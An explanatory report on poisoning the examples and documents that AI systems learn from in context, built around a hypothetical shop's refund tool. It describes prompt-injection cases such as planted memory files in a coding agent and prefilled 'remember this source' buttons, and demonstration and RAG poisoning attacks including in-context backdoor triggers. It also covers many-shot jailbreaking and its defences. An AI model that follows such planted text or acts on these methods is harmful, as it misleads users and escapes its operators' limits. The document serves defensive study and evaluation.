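Attackers have already exploited systems that learn from their users. Vassilev and colleagues describe three cases in their taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many variants of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, to make it misclassify that family. These attacks corrupted training rather than prompts, but they too relied on operators assuming that the examples users supplied were honest.

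A company that uses a shared collection of examples has to trust people outside the company. In a LangChain guide, the developer clones a public dataset of arithmetic examples, indexes it, and searches it for demonstrations. The index also picks up any examples the developer adds later. Since a clone is a copy, an attacker would presumably have to corrupt the original before the developer cloned it. Publishing a collection carries a different risk. LangSmith lets a company share a dataset through a public link, and anyone with the link can read the examples. An attacker could then see which honest tickets are close to his planned claim and how closely his own example has to match that claim.

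### When a contributor exceeds their authority

Contributors to a store of examples are supposed to influence the output, so it isn't obvious when one has become an attacker. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for a similar problem. Its toolkit, MetaPI, converts existing tests of AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or payment software) into tests of indirect prompt injection. To generate realistic attacks, the toolkit has to distinguish an attack from ordinary influence.

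MetaPI starts from the actions that a task requires, such as paying a bill, and works back to the texts that the agent must read to take them. The owners of those texts are participants, and the owners of any other text the agent comes across are bystanders. If an agent searches an inbox for an electricity bill, the power company is a participant, and the sender of an unrelated email in the same results is a bystander. The bystander should have no influence on the payment, so any attempt by the bystander to redirect it is an attack. The power company is supposed to influence the payment, so Wang and colleagues count an attempt by the company to redirect it as an attack only if the intended result exceeds what the company is entitled to claim or decide. They call this the owner-authority rule.

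A job applicant, for instance, is allowed to write that she is an expert in AI security, but not to tell the recruiter's agent to hire her or to claim that the personnel department has approved her. A company is allowed to change the amount on its own bill, but the same change made through a stranger's email would be an attack. Because the rule concerns authority rather than truth, a false claim of expertise may be fraud, but it isn't prompt injection under this definition.

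The developer put contributors' tickets in the prompt because the tool needs them, so the shop can't treat every attempt to influence the tool as hostile. It has to decide what each contributor is entitled to influence. Wang and colleagues divide text into segments with one owner each, so a resolved ticket would have two owners. The customer owns the message and may describe his own purchase, while the support agent owns the outcome and may decide that one case. Neither is entitled to decide other people's refunds or the customer's next one, but a demonstration influences those decisions.

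Suppose a customer returns an unwanted toaster after 12 days but writes that he has had it for six weeks. The agent checks the order date, sees that the toaster is within the 30-day limit, and correctly approves the refund. The example store keeps only the message and the outcome, so it now appears to show a refund approved after six weeks. The customer created this false precedent without altering the recorded outcome.

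Going by the text alone, the customer stayed within his authority, since he only described his own purchase. But he wants a refund on a later claim, which isn't his to decide. The owner-authority rule depends on the intended result, so it would probably class this as an attack. A filter that reads the ticket can use only its text. MetaPI assumes that attackers can't change system-assigned metadata, which suggests a partial remedy. If the store also kept the order and return dates, the model's input would show a refund after 12 days, whatever the customer wrote.

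The honest reseller from the first section is a harder case because there was no malicious objective to apply the rule to. Asking what each owner may decide still reveals the fault, since the reseller had authority only over its own refunds.

### How the official taxonomies classify it

The standard threat lists that security teams often use have no separate category for poisoned examples, which fit several existing ones. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker controls the training data, the queries, the model itself, or the resources the model takes in while running. A customer who plants a ticket needs control of a resource, which NIST links to indirect prompt injection. If he also files the later claim, he uses query access as well.

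MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. The closest entry, *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070), fits the hostile kettle tickets well. It covers malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes, including content designed to always surface for a particular query. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently through its memory or the earlier messages in a conversation. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) applies when an attacker leaves content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. The same forged ticket could fall under any of the three entries, depending on where the system stores it and how it reaches the model.

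OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, puts more emphasis on persistence. Its top ten for agentic applications, published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the entry describes the main concern as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of processing it once. PointGuard AI, which sells protection against such attacks, summarises the entry in *OWASP ASI06* and includes gradual drift caused by many small changes, and leaks of stored vectors from one customer's data to another's. Both could happen in an example store.

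The choice of category affects which remedies a team looks for, and filters against prompt injection do nothing about a ticket that contains no instructions. MITRE's entry on RAG poisoning fits such a ticket better because the entry explicitly covers false or misleading information.

### Two documented cases

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and some of the tools for making the buttons were freely available.

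The assistant receives the company's text as though the user had typed it, so it has little reason to treat the text as an outsider's. This case is easy to settle under the owner-authority rule, because a financial blog may praise its own articles, but the reader decides which sources the assistant should trust. Microsoft counted only attempts. It reported that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its Copilot assistant.

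In the second case, known as MemoryTrap, security researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept notes about the user's preferences and projects in memory files. In their scenario, a user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project and agrees to install the software packages the project needs. Code in the installation then overwrites the memory files for all of the user's projects. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into its system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative.

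Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), the agent recommended putting it in the project's shared source code and gave no warning. The altered memory persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), which introduces an interview with Habler, says that a poisoned memory can also spread between users and to subagents. Cisco's account describes spread to teammates as a risk but does not demonstrate it.

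The OWASP co-lead cites MemoryTrap as a clear instance of ASI06, but the co-lead also belongs to the Cisco team that found it, so this is not an independent judgement. The attack required malicious code to run on the user's computer, which would have allowed plenty of other harm. Like the Microsoft case, it planted instructions and claims, not worked examples. The two cases are therefore better evidence about weak trust boundaries than about in-context learning.

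Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any script running under the user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install. Under an equivalent policy, the refund tool would accept anything that a support agent's account saves to the store. This would include the misleading toaster ticket, because the agent's account saved it, even though the customer wrote half of it.

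## Measured effects of poisoned examples and documents

Once a hostile ticket is in the store, the damage it can do depends largely on which part the attacker wrote. In the refund tool, customers write the messages, support agents write the outcomes, and a supplier might be able to edit a whole help page. Researchers have tested rough equivalents of all three. Most of the experiments on demonstrations date from 2023 and 2024 and used open models with around 7 billion weights, so they are partly out of date. The experiments on documents continue into 2026.

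### Altered inputs with correct labels

An attacker in the customer's position can change the input of an example but not its label. He et al. tested this with an attack called ICLPoison on five text-classification tasks, including film reviews and news topics. They allowed five small changes per example, which could be synonym swaps, character replacements or extra tokens at the end. They tuned the changes on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, then tried the altered examples on models they couldn't see inside, including GPT-4.

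Synonym substitutions alone lowered GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews from 95.1% to 81.5%, nearly quadrupling its errors. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Llama2-7B must often have reversed its answers or stopped producing valid labels. The difference would matter to an attacker seeking refunds, because invalid output would disrupt the tool without producing a refund.

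Those figures come from the harshest test, in which He and colleagues altered every example in the collection. When they altered a random 10% of the film reviews, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by just over 7%, and at 20% it fell by 15%. Each prompt held five randomly chosen examples, so at least one was altered in 41% of prompts at the 10% level and 67% at the 20% level. This implies that only about a fifth of the affected prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one. One altered example among five evidently does much less harm than five. But a store that selects examples by similarity can put several poisoned ones in the same prompt, which random selection seldom does.

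Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave the attacker more information. In their attack, advICL, the attacker knows the question in advance and sees the probability the model assigns to each label. The attacker can then tailor small typos and word swaps in the demonstrations to that question, leaving the labels and the question unchanged. Human annotators judged around nine in ten of the altered sets to be coherent, grammatical and fluent.

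The study's best-known finding is that more demonstrations make a model less robust, but each extra demonstration also gave the attacker more text to edit. When LLaMA-7B sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, the attack turned 59.4% of its correct answers into wrong ones with one demonstration and 97.7% with eight. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding clean examples weakens a model. It is consistent with the earlier finding by Anwar and colleagues that longer prompts don't help if the attacker controls the same share of the text.

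The film-review results need similar caution because the attack's success rate rose from 41.9% with one demonstration to 56.4% with eight, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.2%. The success rate rose because accuracy without an attack increased from 69.0% to 92.2%, which left more correct answers that the attack could change.

An attacker who must tailor edits to each question could do little to a store that serves thousands of customers, so Wang and colleagues also made a version of the attack that works on questions the attacker has never seen. It succeeded in up to 72.3% of cases on the encyclopedia task.

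### Wrong labels and irrelevant examples

A dishonest support agent, or someone who has taken over an agent's account, could change the outcomes instead. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared this attack with several others in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*. Their main tests used LLaMA-2-7B on six text-classification tasks, with eight examples per prompt, chosen either at random or by similarity to the question. They defined an attack's success rate as the share of the model's normal accuracy that it removes.

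| What the attacker changed | Success with random examples | Success with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| The question (average of three attacks) | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| Inputs of the demonstrations (advICL) | 24.1% | 31.5% |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| Labels, in a variant called "Fix" | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| Half the store, replaced with irrelevant examples | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The column for similar examples uses the search method that was most accurate without an attack. Its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 79.9% for random examples.

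Swapped labels did by far the most damage, and irrelevant examples did very little. For the refund tool, this suggests that write access to outcomes is much more dangerous than write access to messages, and that filling the example store with blender tickets would do little harm to decisions on a kettle claim.

The ICLPoison experiments seem to show the opposite, but they tested a weak version of the label attack. Random labels lowered Llama2-7B's score on film reviews by only 6.5 points, while altered inputs lowered it by 70. With only two labels, a random one is right half the time, whereas Yu and colleagues swapped labels deliberately.

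They also concluded that choosing demonstrations by similarity protects a model against attacks on the question but makes it more vulnerable to attacks on the demonstrations, because the model relies on them too heavily. The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Averaged over the three demonstration attacks in the table, the success rate rises only from 57.6% to 59.1%, and it falls for one of them.

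The table also leaves out the threat that matters most to the shop, which is a dishonest customer submitting a ticket that the search retrieves and that then changes the answer. The study didn't test both steps together. Its demonstration attacks altered examples that were already going into the prompt, and its attack on the store added only irrelevant examples.

The success rate of advICL can depend heavily on the set-up. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues reported 100% success on LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations. Yu and colleagues also used eight demonstrations, but on the next generation of the same model, and got 14.3%. The newer model may be more robust, or the two teams may have limited the edits differently. Neither figure alone shows how strong the attack is.

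Yu and colleagues found that examples altered by advICL for one model did not work on another. Most of their other attacks worked on other models of similar size, with success rates of 15% to 40%. Increasing model size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced success by only about 6 percentage points on average. Swapped labels had less effect on models trained to follow instructions, as the earlier results on Flan-PaLM would suggest.

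### Forcing one answer

Lowering a model's accuracy is of limited use to an attacker who needs a specific output, such as approval of a refund. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) tests an attacker who wants the model to give the same answer to every input, in this case to call every film review positive. The attacker publishes the model, has full access to its internals, and adds a few out-of-place tokens to each demonstration.

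The paper's tests include Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. With eight altered demonstrations, its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 81.0% to zero, while its accuracy on positive ones rose from 97.4% to 100%. On an even mix of reviews, overall accuracy would be 50%, which is what random guessing would produce, even though the attacker would get the answer he wanted every time. If the shop monitored only overall accuracy, it could easily mistake a tool that approves every claim for one that has become unreliable.

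The attack was much weaker in a shorter prompt. Llama 3.1 still classified 73.4% of negative reviews correctly with two altered demonstrations, but only 8.2% with four. Adding clean examples to the prompt with four altered ones raised accuracy on negative reviews to 41.8% if the clean examples came first and 43.8% if they came last. On an older model, Vicuna-7b, clean examples helped a great deal when they came first but not at all when they came last. Kossen and colleagues found that models gave more weight to the most recent labelling, which would lead one to expect the opposite, so the placement of clean examples is not a dependable remedy.

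Zhou and colleagues also tried an attack modelled on advICL. With eight demonstrations, it did not lower Llama 3.1's accuracy on negative reviews, although it had worked on the model's predecessors. A stronger attack did work on Llama 3.1. It requires access that no customer has, but the tokens it adds still worked when the team moved them to other sets of demonstrations.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, showed that examples in a prompt can create one without changing the model's weights. Their attack, ICLAttack, adds an ordinary sentence to some of the examples in one class, such as the negative film reviews. When the same sentence appears in a new review, the model tends to label that review negative.

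Every label in the prompt is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Testing the model on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal much either. On film reviews, OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, was 91.2% accurate with clean examples and 91.3% accurate with poisoned ones. When the trigger was present, the model classified 99.8% of positive reviews as negative. The attack's success rate averaged about 95% across three tasks and five sizes of OPT, and was 86.6% on a Falcon model with 180 billion weights.

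Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole deployment, including which examples the model sees. In one version of the attack, the trigger must also appear in the new input. In another, the trigger is the wording of the template around the examples, so the user's input can be clean, but the attacker must control the software.

A dishonest customer can meet part of this requirement because he writes both his old tickets and his new claim. He can't choose the other examples, and he needs honest agents to approve the tickets that carry his trigger. The attack's success also depended on the trigger's position. With OPT-6.7B, moving the trigger sentence from the end of each text to the beginning cut the success rate from 99.8% to 36.2%, and placing it at a random position cut it to 19.8%. Success stayed above 90% once more than four examples carried the trigger, but the refund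 tool shows only four examples. A shorter prompt might need fewer examples with the trigger, though presumably most of its examples would still have to carry it.

### Poisoned documents

Far more recent work deals with documents. Poisoning accounts for 28.4% of the literature on RAG security in the survey by Mu and colleagues, more than any other topic. Because a poisoned text must meet the two conditions described earlier, being retrieved and changing the answer, the success rate is a product,

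P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

and an attack can fail on either factor.

Some early attacks worked mainly on getting a poisoned passage retrieved. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, describes one that altered individual tokens in a passage until it resembled a set of questions. The search may well return such a passage, but reading it doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

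*PoisonedRAG* (2024) presents an attack designed to meet both conditions, and later work usually starts from it. The attacker knows the question, picks a wrong answer, and adds five texts for that question to the collection, without needing access to the model or the search system. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with 2,681,468 clean texts to search, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. Five rival methods all stayed below 70%. The five texts can be effective at about 0.0002% of the collection because the attack depends on their share of the few passages the model reads.

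Five insertions per question is a lot to assume, since an outsider may get only one chance to edit a page. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. It reports that both versions of its attack, CorruptRAG, outperformed existing methods on several datasets.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) then compared five attacks under the same limit of one document per question: PoisonedRAG, both versions of CorruptRAG, AuthChain (a single-document attack from 2025), and the paper's own attack, also called ToxicRAG. The tests used 100 target questions from each of three datasets and four open models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, with the range across the four models.

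| Attack | A poisoned document ranked first | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 74% | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | 65% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 47% | 86–91% |

The attacks that most often got a poisoned document ranked first were the least successful at changing the answer. Every attack got at least one poisoned document into the top five for every question, so retrieval did not limit any of them. The attacks seem to have differed mainly in how persuasive their documents were. PoisonedRAG's documents assert the wrong answer, while ToxicRAG's present it as a correction to an earlier belief and attribute it to supposed authorities, which gives the model a reason to discard older passages that disagree.

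Lu and colleagues warn that this is only an association. Their retrieval figures also include documents planted for other questions, so they don't show how often the right poisoned document came first.

Getting a poisoned document retrieved was harder on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, and the results there more clearly separate retrieval from the document's effect on the answer. ToxicRAG got a poisoned document into the top five search results for 66% of questions and changed 61–63% of answers, so it seems to have changed the answer nearly every time the model read its document. PoisonedRAG reached the top five for 88% of questions but changed only 34–43% of answers.

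### Why fluent claims replaced odd strings

A fluent false claim can use the same words to match a question and to supply a false answer. For example, a passage about who played a part in a film naturally resembles a question about who played it, and also provides an answer the model can use. A string of odd tokens can raise a passage's similarity score or disturb a model's internal activity, but it makes no claim that the model could use in its answer. Current language models can easily generate fluent false passages.

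Fluent poisoned text is also harder to remove by paraphrasing. In one of the ICLPoison tests, He and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the poisoned film reviews before Llama2-7B used them. Accuracy recovered from 20.4% to 80.2% where the attack had added meaningless tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% where it had substituted synonyms, because rewording keeps the meaning and the synonyms had become part of it. A good paraphrase would preserve a false claim for the same reason.

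The most dangerous ticket for the shop therefore probably looks like all the others. A fluent ticket describing a refund for an unwanted toaster after 60 days already misrepresents what the shop does.

### Small collections and small samples

The high success rates for ToxicRAG were measured on very small collections. Natural Questions has over 2.6 million passages, but Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 relevant to their questions and added 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half the index was poisoned. Each question had little more than one clean passage, which left a poisoned document almost nothing to displace. ToxicRAG had its lowest success rates on MS MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages, although the questions also differed.

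In the broadest comparison so far, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets but were significantly less effective on the expanded ones. If the expanded sets contain more unpoisoned passages closely related to each question, this drop is expected, because those passages take places in the prompt that poisoned ones would otherwise fill. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate in a collection of millions of passages suggests that size alone offers little protection, since most of the extra passages are unrelated to the question.

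Fang and colleagues also tested more elaborate systems, including ones that search repeatedly, hold long conversations or act as agents. All remained susceptible, so a developer can't assume that adding steps to the pipeline will solve the problem.

Many of the differences between attacks are too small to trust. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points. On the same model, Llama 3 8B, ToxicRAG scored 88% and AuthChain 83%. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, may have used different questions for different attacks, and don't claim statistical significance. In their separate comparison of search models, what appears to be the same set-up on Natural Questions scored 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's 5-point lead over AuthChain but much smaller than the gap between ToxicRAG and PoisonedRAG, so persuasive documents probably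 do have an advantage, even if the exact ranking of attacks is unreliable.

The same language model wrote ToxicRAG's documents, checked them and judged whether the attacks succeeded. Three researchers labelled answers to validate the model's judgments, which reduces the concern, but an independent judge would have been better.

### Known questions, few answers and older models

Critics of these experiments often object that the attacker knows the exact question in advance. The objection is fair for a public encyclopedia, where anyone might ask anything in any words, but much weaker for the refund tool, because the customer who plants a ticket can also write the later claim.

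Other choices in the experiments make them less relevant to the shop. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies several attackers who each want a different wrong answer to the same question, so it excludes questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. A refund decision is a yes-or-no question. The only wrong answer to a late claim is to approve it, so two dishonest customers would reinforce each other even without coordinating.

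The attacks in these experiments had to overcome what the models already knew about praise and criticism, or about who starred in which film. The refund tool's prior is weak, so an attack on the shop might need fewer hostile examples than the published results suggest.

The effects could be larger or smaller in current models, because the models tested are older. GPT-4, the most capable model in the demonstration experiments described here, is several generations old. The two newer tests discussed earlier, Krishna Kumar's with flipped labels and the one by Liu, Wang and colleagues with reckless examples, gave mixed results, and neither used attacks optimised against the model. The document experiments are more recent, but even ToxicRAG used models with at most 8 billion weights and did not test any defences.

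### What a success rate says about a live system

Several of these papers report success rates of about 95% or more, but the figures measure different things. advICL's 97.7% counts any wrong answer as a success. ICLAttack's 95% is the share of inputs with the trigger, taken only from classes other than the target, that the model gave the target label. PoisonedRAG's 97% is the share of targeted questions that got the attacker's chosen answer. ToxicRAG also requires that the model did not give that answer before the attack. These definitions are nearly equivalent on a task with two labels, where the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, but they can differ widely on a task with many labels.

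All of these rates also assume that the attacker has already got his text into the system. Lu and colleagues say explicitly that whether a real deployment would allow this is outside the scope of their evaluation. Suppose the shop's agents mistakenly approve half of a customer's bogus claims, so that half of his tickets enter the store with the outcome he wants. Suppose the search then returns such a ticket for 60% of his later claims, and the model follows it 90% of the time. His chance of success is

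0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

A laboratory that started with the ticket already in the prompt would report 90% for the same attack.

The lower figure is not very reassuring if the customer can try again. With ten independent attempts, his chance of getting at least one bad refund is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a ticket that fooled the model once would probably do so again and an alert agent would probably keep refusing. Each attempt also requires a purchase and leaves a ticket in his name, so he may be limited by how many tickets he can file before someone at the shop reads them together.

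## Examples supplied in the conversation

A customer who can type examples into the conversation doesn't need to file tickets. Suppose the shop lets customers chat with its refund tool. One of them pastes in a long, made-up record of the tool approving late refunds on unwanted goods, then adds his own late claim. His examples reach the tool without an agent approving them or a search finding them, and he can supply as many as fit in the prompt.

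Users are often entitled to supply examples. If someone pastes three of her own product reviews into a chat assistant and asks for a fourth in the same style, the assistant should copy her style. But a shop that deploys an assistant decides who gets a refund, and the company that made the model decides which requests it should refuse from anyone. Under the owner-authority rule that Wang and colleagues proposed for agents, a user's examples become an attack when the user intends them to change one of those limits. However, the model can learn a reviewing style and a lax refund rule by the same process.

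Chat models receive some training in telling the system, user and assistant apart. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes how developers train almost all of them on prompts with marked roles. The model learns to treat system text as authoritative and to expect errors or harmful requests in user text. It also learns to expect that assistant text will normally show it behaving as its developer wants. An invented dialogue exploits this last expectation because it contains user-written text that looks like the assistant's own replies.

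### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the limits set in its training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies one that works through examples alone. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with requests that the real model would refuse, then adds their own request. This became practical in 2023, when the maximum prompt length grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models, including GPT-4.

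The basic attack needed access to a model's API, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation. A business that builds its own chat tool on such an API has to enforce that restriction itself.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of the examples followed a power law:

−E[log P(unwanted reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of the unwanted reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. K is the value that this average approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's intercept and reflects how unlikely the reply was to begin with. The slope, α, measures how quickly the model learns from the examples.

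Suppose the unwanted reply is the single word "yes", with K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5. The table shows the probability of that reply and how it changes if a mitigation doubles the intercept or halves the slope.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
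| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

If the intercept doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result, and a longer prompt can supply them. If the slope halves, the attacker needs the square of the original number, so 64 examples become 4,096. Adding examples would have no effect if the slope were zero.

In the original study, ordinary safety training made the unwanted reply less likely at the outset but did not reduce how quickly it became more likely as examples were added. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1. Training the model specifically to resist the attack also failed once the prompt was long enough. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports more success with methods that classify and modify the prompt before the model receives it. In one case, such a method cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic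 was still studying how much these methods reduced the model's usefulness.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks, and steeper slopes in larger models. If the same process drives both the attack and ordinary in-context learning, a defence that flattens the slope might make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples, which would be a serious drawback for a product like the refund tool.

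However, in-context learning may not fully explain why many-shot attacks work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the prompt mattered more than the content of the examples, and that even harmless or meaningless filler could weaken a model's refusals. They tested mostly open models, relied on a single model as judge, and in most tests combined the filler with a malicious instruction. Still, if they are right, a filter that checks only for harmful examples would miss some attacks.

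### Training against the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter of whom had also worked on the original study, did flatten the slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining two measures. They stripped the model's real role markers from user input, which forces attackers to use made-up labels instead, and they fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 cases. These included attacks that ended in a proper reply, half with real markers and half with made-up labels, along with ordinary conversations and number sequences.

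The table gives the share of replies that two model judges rated appropriate after the longest attacks, which in most tests had 48 examples. Where the judges disagreed, it gives both figures.

| Test | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
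| Insults to the user | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Stripping the markers did not change the slope on the insults test. Fine-tuning eliminated the slope on that test, but some remained on the first set of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, which would need a prompt roughly four times as long as this model accepts. Many newer models accept prompts of that length, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same training would protect them.

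They attribute their success mainly to the made-up labels in the training data. Without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not resist attacks that differed from those it was trained on. They also suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because a small model couldn't interpret unfamiliar labels. That would explain why Anil and colleagues found that unusual labels, if anything, made the attack more effective on Claude 2.0.

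The fine-tuned model learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, its ordinary conversation got somewhat worse. Across a varied set of normal conversations, the judges preferred the original model's reply in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18–22%. They rarely considered either reply inappropriate on its own, so the difference seems to be mostly stylistic.

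This kind of training covers limits that apply almost everywhere, such as not insulting the user. It wouldn't teach a model to refuse a refund after 45 days, because such a refund is harmless in itself and another shop might allow it. The refund limit comes from the developer and appears only in the prompt, where the customer's examples can directly weaken its effect on the model.

### Adding one safe example

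*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* presents SafeEnd, a defence that takes less compute because it does not change the model's weights. SafeEnd adds one demonstration after the user's question, just before the model replies. The demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal and is the same for every user and model.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the defense reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The undefended rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were lower, at 10.2% and 10.5%, and fell to 4.5% and 4.2%. The paper is inconsistent about how many examples the attacks used to reach the undefended rates on the two open models. Its main table lists both rates under 32 examples, but its text gives 64 examples for the Llama rate and 256 for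 the Qwen rate.

SafeEnd's measured side effects were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a reply to a 64-example prompt, and Llama's average score on seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On one test of how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests, Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, compared with 28.0% under a rival method that required 4.2 hours of retraining. On another, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

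The position of the safe example mattered a great deal. On Llama, attack success was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. The paper builds on the gradient-step account, in which the harmful examples push the model's internal activity in one direction and the safe one pulls it back. If every example had equal weight, one safe example could hardly cancel 32 harmful ones, so the paper argues that safety training makes a refusal unusually powerful. But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an example placed after the question can't change how the model represents the question, only how it replies. A simpler explanation may be that models give more weight to recent examples, as Kossen and colleagues found with flipped labels.

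The reason SafeEnd works matters to a shop that wants to adapt it, perhaps by ending every prompt with an example of a refused late refund. If SafeEnd works because the example comes last, the method might work for the shop too, though it could also make the tool too strict about refunds for faulty goods. If it works because safety training has made refusals strong, it probably wouldn't work for the shop, because the model has no comparable training on the shop's refund rule.

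SafeEnd cut the success rate of two attacks that escalate over several turns to 0.0% on all four models, in one case from 100%. A result this clean needs independent replication. The main tests also used existing attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker would design a prompt around the added example.

### Bad examples and unrelated questions

The two defences above aim to stop models from following harmful patterns in a prompt. Bad examples on one subject can also affect how a model answers harmless questions on another. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first observed it in models whose weights they had changed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

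Afonin and colleagues later reported a similar effect from examples in a prompt, without any training. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, according to Liu and colleagues, who ran the framing experiment with reckless advice on money and extreme sports. Instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

This does not necessarily conflict with the many-shot results, which concern whether a model complies with harmful requests. When Anil and colleagues filled a prompt with only discriminatory examples, the model still refused requests that involved deception, and they needed a more varied set of examples to overcome its refusals. Emergent misalignment concerns the quality of a model's answers to ordinary requests, which it has no reason to refuse.

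The earlier prompts presented harmful answers as completed exchanges and left the assistant's next reply open, so they both exposed the model to harmful text and gave it a pattern to continue. Liu and colleagues separated the two by comparing demonstrations with documents.

For each subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied to all 64 questions with each of ten separately drawn sets of eight answers, which gave 640 replies per condition. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted a reply as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

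The gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 percentage points for finance (95% interval 19.8 to 41.1) and 31.6 for sports (22.0 to 41.6). All ten sets of examples produced a gap in both subjects, but its size ranged from 11 to 44 points depending on the examples. Two people labelled 320 of the replies without knowing which condition each came from, and a third settled their few disagreements. They found similar gaps, with 31.3% against zero for finance and 26.3% against 1.3% for sports.

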